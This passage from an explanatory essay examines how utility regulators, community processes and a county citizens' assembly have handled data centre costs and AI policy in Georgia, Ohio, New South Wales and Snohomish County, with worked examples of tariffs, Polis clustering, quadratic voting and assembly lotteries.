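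Democrats won two races on 3 November 2026 despite those concessions. Hubbard, whose first term lasted only a year because the state was putting delayed elections back on schedule, beat Fitz Johnson again and won a six-year term. Shelia Edwards took an open seat from the Republicans. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races, according to Swartz, including over $3 million from pro-industry groups supporting Edwards's opponent, Josh Tolbert. In *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, Newsweek's Tom Sanders (2026) reports that Tricia Pridemore, the Republican who vacated that seat, now works for a company that builds data centres.

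From January 2027, Democrats will hold three of the five seats. Hubbard plans an "affordability docket", a series of hearings on why bills are high and how to lower them, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator* (2026). One commissioner conceded in 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) that reversing old decisions will be difficult. But when the old commission approved the expansion, it said it would have "ample time to alter or reverse certification" if Georgia Power failed to sign up enough data centres, though each contract the company signs makes this option harder to use.

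### Ohio's data centre tariff

Unlike Georgians, Ohio residents do not elect their utility commissioners, so they influence PUCO through the governor, the legislature and the commission's own hearings. PUCO still adopted one of the country's stricter sets of terms for data centres.

By 2025 AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centres because it had more requests than it could handle. It had applied to PUCO for a large-load tariff in May 2024, and two coalitions then proposed rival versions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and an affiliate of Meta backed one. AEP Ohio backed the other, along with PUCO's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents households (PUCO, 2025).

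The technology companies' version would have covered customers of 50 MW or more in any industry, but only if AEP Ohio proved that its transmission lines were short of capacity. It would also have let customers leave early for one year's fee, according to S&P Global. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state advocate, argues in *Quick Facts* (2026) that this would have shifted more costs onto households. PUCO unanimously adopted the stricter version in July 2025.

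AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the main terms:

- **Size.** The tariff covers new data centres and expansions of 25 MW or more. AEP Ohio adds together several smaller buildings on one site.
- **Length.** The contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years, plus eight years.
- **Minimum payment.** The customer pays for a large share of the capacity it reserved, up to 85 per cent, even if it uses less.
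- **Exit fee.** A customer can leave early only after five full years beyond the build-up period, and must then pay three years of minimum charges.
- **Collateral.** A customer without both a strong credit rating and ample cash must provide security for half of its minimum charges over the whole contract.

Data centres that already had service or a contract kept their old terms. In April 2026, PUCO approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centres, on top of the tariff, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

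A further order in August dealt with the price of the electricity itself. AEP Ohio buys power at auction for customers who have not chosen another supplier, and a huge data centre suddenly joining that group could raise the price for everyone in it. A data centre must now give 180 days' notice before joining, and AEP Ohio will buy power for it separately and charge it the full cost, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026).

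### A customer that reserves 100 MW and uses 40

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 MW from AEP Ohio and, once the build-up period is over, never uses more than 40. The utility has already built lines and substations for 100. For a customer that reserves more than 75 MW, the tariff sets the minimum at 57.5 MW plus all the capacity above 75 MW, with a ceiling of 85 per cent of the total:

57.5 + (100 − 75) = 82.5 MW

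The ceiling would be 85 MW, so it makes no difference here. The often-quoted 85 per cent minimum applies only to customers that reserve more than about 117 MW, and the minimum for a customer that reserves 50 MW is about 73 per cent.

If the equipment costs $10,000 a month for each megawatt of capacity, and the utility charges the same amount, equipment for 100 megawatts costs $1 million a month. The $10,000 figure is invented to keep the sums simple and excludes the electricity itself. Before the tariff, the minimum was 65 per cent, according to the law firm Vorys.

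| Rule | Capacity the data centre pays for | It pays each month | Left over each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 40 MW | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Earlier minimum of 65 per cent | 65 MW | $650,000 | $350,000 |
| Present tariff | 82.5 MW | $825,000 | $175,000 |

The utility's shareholders may absorb the remaining amount at first. At the next rate case, however, the utility can ask the commission to count the equipment among its costs, which the commission then spreads over all customers. With no minimum, households and other businesses could pay $600,000 a month for capacity they never asked for. The tariff reduces that by about 70 per cent, but the rest remains unless another customer takes up the spare capacity.

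The data centre would also owe 36 × $825,000, or $29.7 million, if it left on the earliest permitted date. That is a large sum for a speculative developer but small for a company spending billions of dollars on servers.

### The queue after the tariff

Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30,000 MW (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). Peak demand from all the utility's existing customers has ranged from 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years. When AEP Ohio asked the developers to pay for an engineering study, the requests fell to about 13,000 MW. By February 2026, customers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original total (New Project Media, *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*).

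AEP Ohio regards this as proof that the tariff filtered out speculative projects. Critics reply that the company had overstated demand, and the dispute has reached the state's supreme court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. The two accounts can both be true, because a request that costs almost nothing is weak evidence that anyone will build, and developers often ask several utilities for the same power while they look for a site. In either case, Ohio might have built for 30,000 MW if developers had not had to pay a deposit.

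Demand has since risen again. In October 2026, AEP Ohio's parent company reported a contract for a single 10,400 MW data centre in Ohio, nearly twice the February total (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). SoftBank, the Japanese investor behind the project, plans about 10,200 MW of gas-fired generation to go with it (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). The tariff screens out developers who cannot commit money, but it does not test whether those who can are right about the demand for AI twelve years from now.

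### How residents take part in a case

Most commissions follow a procedure like a trial, and the AEP Ohio case is a fair example of it.

1. The utility files its proposal with evidence on costs.
2. Organisations with a stake in the result ask to become parties, which lets them demand documents, call experts and cross-examine the utility's witnesses.
3. Residents who are not parties can write to the commission or speak at a public hearing. PUCO held one in Columbus on 3 January 2025, in the middle of the expert hearings.
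4. The parties negotiate, and some or all of them may propose a settlement.
5. The commission accepts, changes or rejects it. A party that loses can ask for a rehearing and then go to court.

The important bargaining often takes place at the fourth step, where ordinary residents cannot take part. In Ohio, the Consumers' Counsel represented households at this step and signed the settlement that regulators approved. In Georgia, part of the commission's staff argues for the public interest. These staff members first recommended 3,000 MW and then agreed to 9,885 MW, so residents who preferred the original recommendation had to rely on environmental groups to defend it.

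The volume of evidence is another barrier. In the first half of 2025, Georgia's commission heard 64 hours of testimony from 55 sworn witnesses, on more than 2,400 pages of documents, according to the Georgia PSC's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). A utility has specialists who do this work all year, and in most states it can recover at least some of their cost from its customers. Large data centre companies can also afford their own experts, but a residents' group has to raise the money, often for a case that lasts more than a year.

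Even a state advocate can wait years for a decision. In 2023, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel complained to FERC, the federal energy regulator, that nobody was properly overseeing local transmission projects. Howland (2026) reports in *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint* that the complaint was still undecided three years later, by which time utilities had planned more than $4.3 billion of such projects.

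Secrecy is a worse problem in Georgia than in Ohio. The Ohio tariff is a public document with the same terms for every customer, so anyone can do the calculation above. Georgia's rules let Georgia Power negotiate long-term contracts and minimum payments with each customer. The company released its OpenAI contract only with heavy redactions, and withheld energy prices and construction costs, according to Sanders. So although the commission's staff could judge the contract, the public could not check their decision. As with non-disclosure agreements, companies have a fair reason to keep prices from competitors, but that reason is weaker when the seller is a monopoly whose other customers may have to cover a shortfall.

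### Who pays for the new power plants

Data centres can in principle lower other people's bills, as utilities argue, because much of a utility's cost is fixed and a new customer can share it. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and delivers 100 units of electricity, or $10 million a unit. A data centre then buys 20 more units. If serving it adds $150 million to the annual cost, the average falls to about $9.6 million a unit. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to about $10.8 million. To keep other customers' bills from rising, the data centre must pay at least the extra cost it causes, for as long as that cost lasts.

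Some evidence from Georgia supports the utilities. Swartz (2026), in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*, reports that base rates have not risen since the freeze and that bills fell slightly in 2026, while data centres and manufacturers drove profits at Southern Company, Georgia Power's owner. Georgia Power's chief executive, Kim Greene, says that data centres are paying more so that families can pay less.

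But customers have not yet paid for most of the new plants. Construction will cost about $16.5 billion, and customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades once financing and operating costs are included, according to Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*. Georgia Power's guarantee in case expected customers do not appear covers three years of that time. In 2022 the company expected to need 400 MW of extra capacity over seven years, and by 2025 it expected to need 8,500 MW. Krugman (2026), in *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last*, concludes from the company's filings that it could still pass data centre costs on to consumers.

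The promised $15 a month is also hard to check. It means that the next base rates will be $15 lower than they would otherwise have been, so if Georgia Power would have asked for an increase of $25, households will still pay $10 more. Nobody can observe the rates that would have applied without data centres, so the promise depends on a model that the commission will have to examine. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, told Kann and Swartz that the benefits rest on "theoretical assumptions".

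The evidence from Ohio is less favourable. The price of electricity supply rose by 10 to 35 per cent for many households in June 2025, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which lists growing demand from data centres as a source of pressure on prices. PUCO's tariff could not have prevented this, because it covers the cost of the wires, while federally supervised regional markets set most of the price of power. Those markets buy capacity in advance according to forecasts, so even data centres that are never built can raise bills. Critics express this concern in Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*.

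Manufacturers doubt that the tariff protects other customers at all. An expert for their trade body testified that it could create several billion dollars in new costs, and the group complains that PUCO approved it without a supporting analysis (Ohio Manufacturers’ Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025)). The tariff could have this effect if its strict terms drove away customers who would have shared the fixed costs, but the large contracts signed since its approval make that less likely. Manufacturers also have an interest in keeping such terms from spreading to their own factories.

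Five data centre companies gave $8.4 million towards bill assistance for AEP Ohio's customers, enough to help about 21,000 people, according to *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026). That is roughly $400 each. Unlike a minimum payment under the tariff, this was a gift, and the companies can decide not to repeat it.

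## A community's terms for a data centre in the Southern Highlands, Australia

An operator that generates its own electricity avoids most of a utility commission's scrutiny. Cloud Carrier, a Sydney company, plans to power a data centre campus with its own large gas-fired plant near Moss Vale, a town in the Southern Highlands of New South Wales. The local council does not decide on the largest part of the plan, and the state has no procedure for residents to force a binding vote. In September 2026 four organisations asked residents on what conditions, if any, they would accept the project, which residents could not have expressed in a yes-or-no ballot.

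iTnews' *Cloud Carrier launches Australia’s first liquid-cooled data campus in the Southern Highlands* describes a 67-hectare site that could grow to 300 MW, starting with a 15 MW building. The gas plant to power it has come forward in three separate applications.

| Gas plant | Who decides | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 MW | Wingecarribee Shire Council | Approved |
| 16 MW | Land and Environment Court | Before the court |
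| 673 MW | State government | Developer preparing its environmental study |

Together they come to 703 MW, more than twice the 300 MW the campus was supposed to reach. RenewEconomy's *Protests called as data centre developer super-sizes plans for fossil gas generation* puts the total at more than 20 times the first proposals. A site that relies on its own engines needs spares, which could explain part of the gap, but the plans for the campus may also have grown.

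The closest houses are 500 metres away, according to *Heather Champion's Stop the Gas Plant*, a shire councillor's campaign page. None of the electricity would go to those houses.

### Who decides in New South Wales

The 673 MW plant is a "state significant development", a category of large project that the state decides on instead of the local council. Wingecarribee Shire Council's *Southern Highlands Data Campus Power Station Proposal* explains that the state planning department assesses the application, and either the planning minister or the Independent Planning Commission makes the final decision. The effect resembles preemption in the United States, except that the state takes over the decision on one project at a time rather than overriding a local rule.

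Many data centres go through the same approval process. According to In the Cove's *Two New Data Centres Planned for In and Near the Lane Cove*, the state widened the category in June 2021 to include more of them, as a temporary measure to help the economy recover from the pandemic, and never reversed the change. Councils can only give feedback on such projects.

The NSW Planning Portal's *Southern Highlands Data Campus Power Station* lists eight stages:

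1. The department issues its environmental assessment requirements, known as SEARs, which tell the developer what to study.
2. The developer prepares an environmental impact statement.
3. The department exhibits the statement to the public.
4. It collects the submissions.
5. The developer responds to them.
6. The department assesses the project.
7. It makes a recommendation.
8. The minister or the commission decides.

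In September 2026 the project was at the second stage. The public has its formal say at the third stage, after the developer has settled most of the design and the state has set the list of questions.

Jessica Ryall, a campaigner, has alleged that officials drew up that list of requirements in a hurry. She gave evidence in September to a Senate inquiry into AI. The inquiry covers data centres' impact on communities, according to The Southern Wire's *Community must present a collective voice on gas plant proposal* (2026). Officials were supposed to seek advice from the relevant authorities before issuing the requirements. The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank, reported that Ryall quoted an email in which a departmental planner wrote that they had to issue them "quickly and without consultation" because the developer had threatened legal action. She added that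 the state had since repealed the duty to consult.

This is one side's evidence, but if the email is as she quoted it, the planner had little reason to invent such an unflattering explanation. The officials skipped consultation with other public bodies, not with residents, but residents still have reason to mind. If nobody asks the authorities responsible for water or bushfires what the developer should study, the developer may never be told to study a question they would have raised. By Ryall's account, the developer here got its way with only a threat, whereas the one in Saline Township, Michigan, had to file a lawsuit.

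One resident told the senators that the developer's consultation was little more than "a PowerPoint presentation and a few Post-it notes". The committee also heard that nobody had assessed the project as a single plan, because the developer had split it into several applications. The split makes it easier to approve each part without considering the combined noise, exhaust and water use, though it did not hide the 673 MW plant, which has drawn the most attention of the three.

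A Senate inquiry can question witnesses in public, so it is closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than anything else residents have had so far. But it cannot refuse the power plant, because the states are responsible for development approvals, as Clayton Utz's *NSW draws the line* notes. Some projects also need federal environmental approval.

The NSW Government wants data centres, and has put 15 projects worth $51.9 billion through an authority meant to speed up investment. Under its "user pays" policy framework, as the law firm Clayton Utz summarises it, developers who bear the energy, water and community costs of their projects get faster and more certain approvals. So New South Wales already had terms for data centres when residents of the Southern Highlands wrote theirs. The government that will judge the Moss Vale plant is also promoting the industry the plant would serve.

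### The counter-offer

The four organisers were Regen Labs; RadicalxChange, an international non-profit that develops voting and deliberation methods; the consultancy BWD Strategic; and the local initiative Highlands Homegrown Economy. According to the NSW Government, Highlands Homegrown Economy had already brought together 50 people, including farmers, councillors and business owners, in September 2025 to map the region's economy.

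They launched the "community counter-offer" on Zoom in early September 2026. Carless (2026) reports in *Is there such thing as a 'good' data centre?* that more than 160 people joined from across the country, so the figure is a poor guide to local turnout. Reece Proudfoot of Regen Labs told the meeting that Australia had 225 data centres planned or in development. He argued that "no harm" was too low a standard, and that communities should expect a project to give back more than it takes. Jess Scully, the executive director of RadicalxChange, said nobody had given people the information they needed to offer an informed view.

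The plan was to combine online polling with deliberative sessions, present the results in late October and publish the whole method for other communities to copy. RadicalxChange gives the first stage 12 weeks and lists the subjects that the terms were to cover:

- renewable energy
- safeguards for water and nature
- local jobs and purchasing
- shared ownership, or another way of sharing the benefits
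- continuing oversight in which residents take part

The first item, renewable power, would require the operator to redesign or abandon a 673 MW gas plant, so the counter-offer sought changes to the project itself as well as compensation for consent. The last item comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense because it would give residents a way to question the operator after the data centre opened. Whether it would work depends on details such as who could demand records and what would happen if the operator refused.

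Gaye White, one of the organisers, does not seem to have wanted the project on any terms. She spoke for Highlands Homegrown Economy at the launch. Later that month, as deputy chair of another local group, WinZero, she told the senators that the proposal was "just out of the question" and called for a moratorium on new approvals until national rules were in place. Someone can oppose this project and still want to describe a better one, but her opposition makes it hard to see the exercise as a front for the developer.

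### How Polis finds agreement

The organisers planned to use two tools. The first was Polis, an open-source website for gathering opinions. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's.

The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. A row can be hundreds of numbers long, so the software uses principal component analysis to reduce it to two, preserving as much of the difference between people as possible. These two numbers place each person on a map, where people who voted alike are close together. A second procedure sorts the points into a few clusters, so that everyone is near the centre of their own cluster. The clusters come entirely from the pattern of votes, so nobody has to say whether they are for or against the data centre.

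Suppose 100 residents vote and the software finds a cluster of 80 and a cluster of 20. The statements and figures here are invented.

| Statement | Agree in the cluster of 80 | Agree in the cluster of 20 | Agree overall | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site should burn no gas | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74% | 0.09 |
| The operator should publish its water use every month | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70% | 0.49 |
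| The project would be good for local jobs | 16 (20%) | 18 (90%) | 34% | 0.18 |

The ban on gas would rank first on a simple count of agreement. Polis also scores statements on their agreement across all clusters. It multiplies the clusters' rates of agreement, with a small correction where few people have voted, so one low rate makes the whole product low. The statement on water therefore scores well above the ban on gas, even though fewer people agree with it overall.

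This protects a small cluster from a large one, but it can't protect people who never logged on. If the firmest opponents boycott the exercise, the software will find common ground among everyone else, and the map won't show that they are missing. Statements that win support across clusters also tend to be mild. Nearly everyone can support publishing water figures, but the question that brought people out, whether to allow a very large gas plant near their homes, may score badly because they disagree about it.

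### How quadratic voting measures strength of feeling

Polis shows which statements people agree with but not how much they care about each, so the organisers chose quadratic voting to measure that. Every participant gets the same number of credits to spend on a list of options. Casting n votes for one option takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9.

A resident with 25 credits might spend them like this:

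| Condition | Votes | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power instead of gas | 4 | 16 |
| Safeguards for water | 2 | 4 |
| A share of ownership | 2 | 4 |
| Local jobs | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **25** |

To raise renewable power from four votes to five, she would need the 9 credits she spent on the other three conditions, so she would give up five votes to gain one. Under the quadratic rule, five neighbours with one vote each could then match her. If each person could instead hand out 25 votes freely, she could put all 25 on renewable power, and it would take 25 neighbours with one vote each to match her.

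RadicalxChange says this lets intensity count "without a loud minority dominating". That holds as long as the minority does not organise to trade votes, which a campaign group could arrange in an evening. If one resident cares only about gas and another only about water, and each spends all 25 credits on their own cause, each cause gets five votes. If they agree to each buy four votes for their own cause (16 credits) and three for the other's (9 credits), each cause gets seven.

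The result also depends on who writes the list. Residents who want no data centre can say so only if refusal is one of the options. The organisers' question left room for refusal by including the words "if any", but if a ballot listed only conditions, even a determined opponent's votes would count as a ranking of those conditions.

RadicalxChange had used both tools in Sydney a few months earlier, on housing density. It reports that nine in ten of the engaged opponents there would accept a development they disliked if their community had real power over what gets built. This is encouraging for a counter-offer, but the engaged group had only 22 members, some of whom supported density. The condition also matters more than the percentage, because people in the Southern Highlands had no such power over the gas plant and the counter-offer could not give it to them.

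### Whether a workshop can speak for the Southern Highlands

On 10 November, Heilbuth (2026) announced in *An Australian first* that the Southern Highlands community had set new terms for data centre development. Derryn Heilbuth works for BWD Strategic, an organiser of the project, so the account is not independent. Heilbuth treated Australia's need for data centres as largely settled, but where to build them and on what terms as still open.

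A week later Ingrid Skirka replied in a letter to the same publication. Its title states her objection: *A curated workshop does not speak for the Southern Highlands* (Skirka, 2026). Josue Castro, also of BWD Strategic and a speaker at the launch, answered on 8 December with *Criticism welcome on Southern Highlands data centre project but corrections needed*. Castro (2026) accepted that people should criticise the project but disputed the letter's accuracy.

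Skirka's objection is strong on recruitment. Carless describes polling and deliberative sessions in the September plan but mentions no lottery, so the process looks like a stakeholder assembly. Organisers may handpick such a group for a sensible reason, like getting supporters and opponents into the same room, but its views can't be taken as those of the whole shire.

The Sydney project shows that RadicalxChange knows how to deal with this. According to its *Beyond YIMBY vs NIMBY*, the 22 engaged residents only mapped the arguments. The organisers then recruited 150 people to reflect the same neighbourhoods and checked whether they agreed with the first group's conditions. However, only 58 of the 150 returned for the last session, and they were probably the more interested ones. Without a similar second stage, the word "community" in Heilbuth's title is an overstatement.

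The criticism that the four organisers lack a mandate is correct, but it also applies to the opposition campaign. Nobody elected either group, and no public body with power over the project asked the organisers to negotiate. The Southern Wire's *Big turnout for stop the gas plant forum* (2026) reports that the campaign's August forum was well attended, and Dubber's *Large turnout for gas plant hearing* (2026) reports that close to 200 people surrounded the court's representatives at a hearing on the site in May. Those crowds are good evidence of strong feeling but a poor guide to how many people share it.

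Carol Berry, the local member of the federal parliament, has told the state planning minister that she opposes the plant, according to The Southern Wire's *Berry wins praise for data centre stance* (2026). But the politicians closest to Moss Vale do not have the power to decide, and the minister who may have it answers to the whole state.

The lack of a mandate would matter if a developer or minister cited the terms as proof that the Southern Highlands had consented to a data centre. A title that describes the terms as set by the community makes that easier to do. The terms need no mandate if the organisers offer them only as proposals that residents can adopt, amend or ignore.

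Neither Carless's report of the launch nor RadicalxChange's description of the project names a funder or suggests that the developer paid, so the evidence on funding neither supports a charge of bias nor rules one out. The organisers did have some reason to prefer a more detailed answer than "no", because they meant to publish the method as a roadmap for other places, and Proudfoot said the work would have "global resonance". If they published the budget, the donors and the recruitment method, residents could judge for themselves whether the process was biased.

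The terms are not binding. Cloud Carrier can ignore them, the council has no power to impose them on the 673 MW plant, and the state must answer them only if they are submitted at the exhibition stage, where they would be one submission among many. By early December, there was no sign that any of the three had accepted them.

### Social licence

In May 2026, before the counter-offer began, *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) made the general case for such exercises. Stefaan Verhulst co-founded The GovLab, a research group on data and governance, and Claudia Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext.

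The idea of a social licence comes from mining and energy. In the 1990s companies in those industries found that communities could obstruct a project that had every permit it needed if the people who lived with the consequences didn't accept it. No government issues that acceptance, and the community can withdraw it at any time.

Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that data centres are in the same position. They use local water, power and land, while most of the benefits go elsewhere, so a project can be lawful and still seem unfair to its neighbours. Developers who ignore this face delays, lawsuits and cancellations. Verhulst and Chwalisz think a citizens' assembly might fix the problem, because its members have time to learn, question experts and weigh the trade-offs before anyone has made the main decisions. They don't think a publicity campaign or a single consultation meeting will fix it.

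Events elsewhere in the state give some support to the first half of this argument. The developer Goodman planned a data centre called Project Mars in Lane Cove, a suburb of Sydney, 16 metres from the residential boundary and about 160 metres from a primary school. A residents' group told the senators that Goodman had said consultation would not really change its proposal. Goodman withdrew the proposal days later. Liu (2026), in *Community says no to data centres and Goodman withdraws at Lane Cove*, credits the community with the withdrawal and suggests that an American-style backlash may be starting. Goodman may also have had commercial reasons, but state control of planning clearly did not guarantee that the project would go ahead.

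A social licence is harder to treat as a form of accountability. No identifiable forum grants it, so a firm can't know whom it must answer to, and residents can't show when it lapsed. In practice, the community "withdraws" its licence by making a project slow and expensive. This works better when residents have the time and money for a long campaign, and when the developer can easily build elsewhere. Cloud Carrier has an approved gas plant, a case in court and, if Ryall is right, a record of getting its way by threatening legal action.

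An assembly could supply the missing forum, since it has members, a procedure and a written verdict. Chwalisz's organisation exists to promote assemblies, though, and the evidence for this half of the argument is thin. The essay's one worked example is the Data Assembly in New York, where The GovLab and the city's libraries brought residents together to discuss the reuse of data during the Covid-19 pandemic. The residents coped well with a technical subject, but they did not have to decide whether a particular company could build next to their homes, or face a developer's lawyers over the decision.

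No assembly chosen by lottery appears to have decided on a data centre yet. *City residents to have their say on AI and data centre boom* (Price, 2026) announced a "people's assembly" on AI and data centres, planned for Cardiff at the end of October, but this was a chance for local residents to discuss the subject. Its members were not chosen by lottery, and it had no decision to make.

Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that legitimacy is much easier to build at the outset than to recover. In New South Wales, the outset would be before the state issues its assessment requirements, when an assembly could still add questions that the developer must answer. At Moss Vale, the state had already issued those requirements when the counter-offer began.

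## Citizens' assemblies on AI convened by governments

In 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, which has more than 870,000 residents and includes some of Seattle's suburbs, held a citizens' assembly on AI. Its members were chosen by lottery, and an elected council had agreed in advance to hear them, neither of which was true of the exercise at Moss Vale. The council had voted 3–1 for the assembly in July 2025. In June 2026, after three weekends of work, 29 residents approved 35 recommendations on how the county should use AI. The council may adopt, amend or ignore them.

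The idea came from reporting by the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, which obtained records showing that city officials in Washington state used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). In one case, an employee of the city of Bellingham prompted an AI tool to steer its answers about a software contract away from one bidder. The city awarded the $2.7 million contract to a rival that charged $1 million more, according to the HeraldNet editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026).

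Two council members, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, championed the assembly. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran it. The assembly was asked how the county government should use AI, which concerns the county as a customer of AI providers. It did not cover what those providers may build or where operators may put data centres.

Five foundations paid for the assembly. Members received $500 each for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is less than Washington's minimum wage, though the organisers also provided childcare. The 29 members who finished received $14,500 in total, so most of the money probably went on the mailing, the eight facilitators and the months of preparation. A county that wants a second assembly will have to find donors again or pay for it from taxes.

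### How the lottery works

Citizens' assemblies usually hold two lotteries, with a stage in between at which people choose whether to take part.

1. **Invitation.** Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to randomly selected addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. It also delivered about 250 by hand to care providers and social service organisations, to reach people without a permanent address.
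2. **Volunteering.** People who are willing to serve reply and give details such as their age and where they live.
3. **Second lottery.** Software draws a group from the volunteers that matches the population on chosen traits. Snohomish used age, gender, race, ethnicity and geography.

The organisers selected 40 people. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article on the website of the consultancy Barrett and Greene. But some summaries, such as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, state that 40 residents deliberated.

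New America's *Comparing Citizens’ Assemblies across the United States* describes the same procedure in Colorado, where RadicalxChange and its partners wrote to 18,000 random addresses and used a tool called Panelot to select the members. Many different groups can satisfy the quotas, so Panelot chooses among them in a way that gives the volunteer least likely to be selected the highest chance the quotas allow.

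The second lottery is necessary because volunteers differ from the people who ignore the letter. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of adults in a county have a university degree, and that 8 per cent of graduates volunteer but only 2 per cent of other adults do.

| | Graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 4,500 | 10,500 | 15,000 |
| Volunteers | 360 | 210 | 570 |
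| Seats if the lottery ignores education | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Seats with a quota for education | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat with the quota | 1 in 30 | 1 in 7.5 | |

Without a quota, graduates would hold nearly two thirds of the seats. The quota reduces this to 30 per cent, their share of the population, by making each non-graduate volunteer four times as likely to be selected as a graduate volunteer.

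However, the quota can't correct an imbalance in a trait that nobody measured. Suppose a quarter of residents at every level of education are strongly worried about AI. Of every 1,000 letters, 250 reach worried people and 750 reach others. If 6 per cent of the worried people and 2 per cent of the others volunteer, each group provides 15 volunteers. An assembly of 40 would then have about 20 worried members instead of 10, even if it matched the county on age, sex and education. Chance alone would typically change that number by only about three.

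Strong feelings about AI drew some people to the Snohomish assembly. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that she joined because she was "very against AI". Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, hoped to help the county become more efficient. Including both views led to real argument, but nobody knows whether the assembly's mix of views matched the county's. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking volunteers for their opinion on the subject and setting quotas for that too. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, set quotas for how concerned its members were about climate change.

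The mailing list can itself introduce bias. Civic Genius compiled its list from the voter file and tax records, so tenants who were not registered to vote may have had little chance of getting a letter. Eleven people dropped out after the draw, which may also have made the group less balanced, since people who drop out tend to have less free time than those who stay.

### What the members heard

The speakers included university specialists in law and technology, leaders of AI companies, a city council member who also works for the computer maker Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town. A reporter who had investigated local officials' use of ChatGPT also took questions.

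Members then studied a list of the AI tools the county already had, which surprised several of them. It included Microsoft Copilot, licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety, and planning software from Oracle, which leases the Abilene data centre. Another tool, Cora, suggests questions for the people who answer emergency calls. Some members worried that it might eventually replace these workers.

No county employee addressed the assembly. The county's communications director told KNKX that the executive branch had kept its staff away to protect the independence of the process. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several members wanted to question the officials whose work they were writing rules for. The concern about independence is understandable, since staff might have steered members towards what the county already did, but their absence meant that, in Bovens's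 terms, the forum never questioned the actor. The organisers could have had staff answer questions for an afternoon and then leave.

The company leaders came as experts and did not have to account for their own products. One of them, Al Hleileh, is the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company that deals in government purchasing. He recalled that members wanted to know what happens to their data when a supplier is sold, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision on a permit or a benefit. These are good questions to put to a supplier. His praise for the assembly deserves some caution, because his company helped to produce the article that quotes him.

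Data centres were a minor topic. In one exercise, members acted out a public meeting at which a resident confronted an elected official about new data centres. Rhodes complained that facilitators were "very dismissive" when anyone raised the environment and kept returning the group to the set question. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some discussion the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix to the final report.

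Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls directly. She had good reason to hold members to their question, since an assembly with a vague question tends to produce vague answers. But the county does control land use, and within three weeks of the assembly's last session the council imposed an emergency moratorium on data centre development for at least six months while it works on permanent rules (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The council had not asked the assembly's members, who had just spent 40 hours on AI, about the AI decision in which it had most power over a private firm.

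### The 80 per cent rule

Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80 per cent of the votes to pass. With 29 people voting, the threshold was 24 votes, so any six members could block a proposal. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Proposals that won more than half of the votes but less than 80 per cent were included in the final report, labelled "broad support".

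The members recommended that the county should:

- tell residents immediately and plainly when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose when staff have used AI to answer an email
- ensure that humans always make the final decisions
- have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident, and offer a way to appeal
- audit AI systems for accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency, with riskier systems on a different schedule from safer ones
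- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
- create a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees

The one recommendation that passed unanimously would allow the county to use AI only where, all things considered, it is the best solution to a problem. That standard is hard to object to, but almost any department could claim to meet it.

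A proposal that AI should be a tool for employees, and not a way to replace an entire department or class of job, failed with 79 per cent support. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour, one short of the threshold. A high threshold gives the council confidence that a recommendation has support from people who disagree about AI in general, much as Polis favours statements that appeal to every cluster. But it also removes proposals on the subjects that most divide residents, which are often those on which a council most needs advice. Publishing the failed proposals with their level of support was therefore sensible, because a council member who reads only the 35 recommendations that passed would not learn that nearly four fifths of the assembly wanted to protect county jobs.

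### From the county to its suppliers

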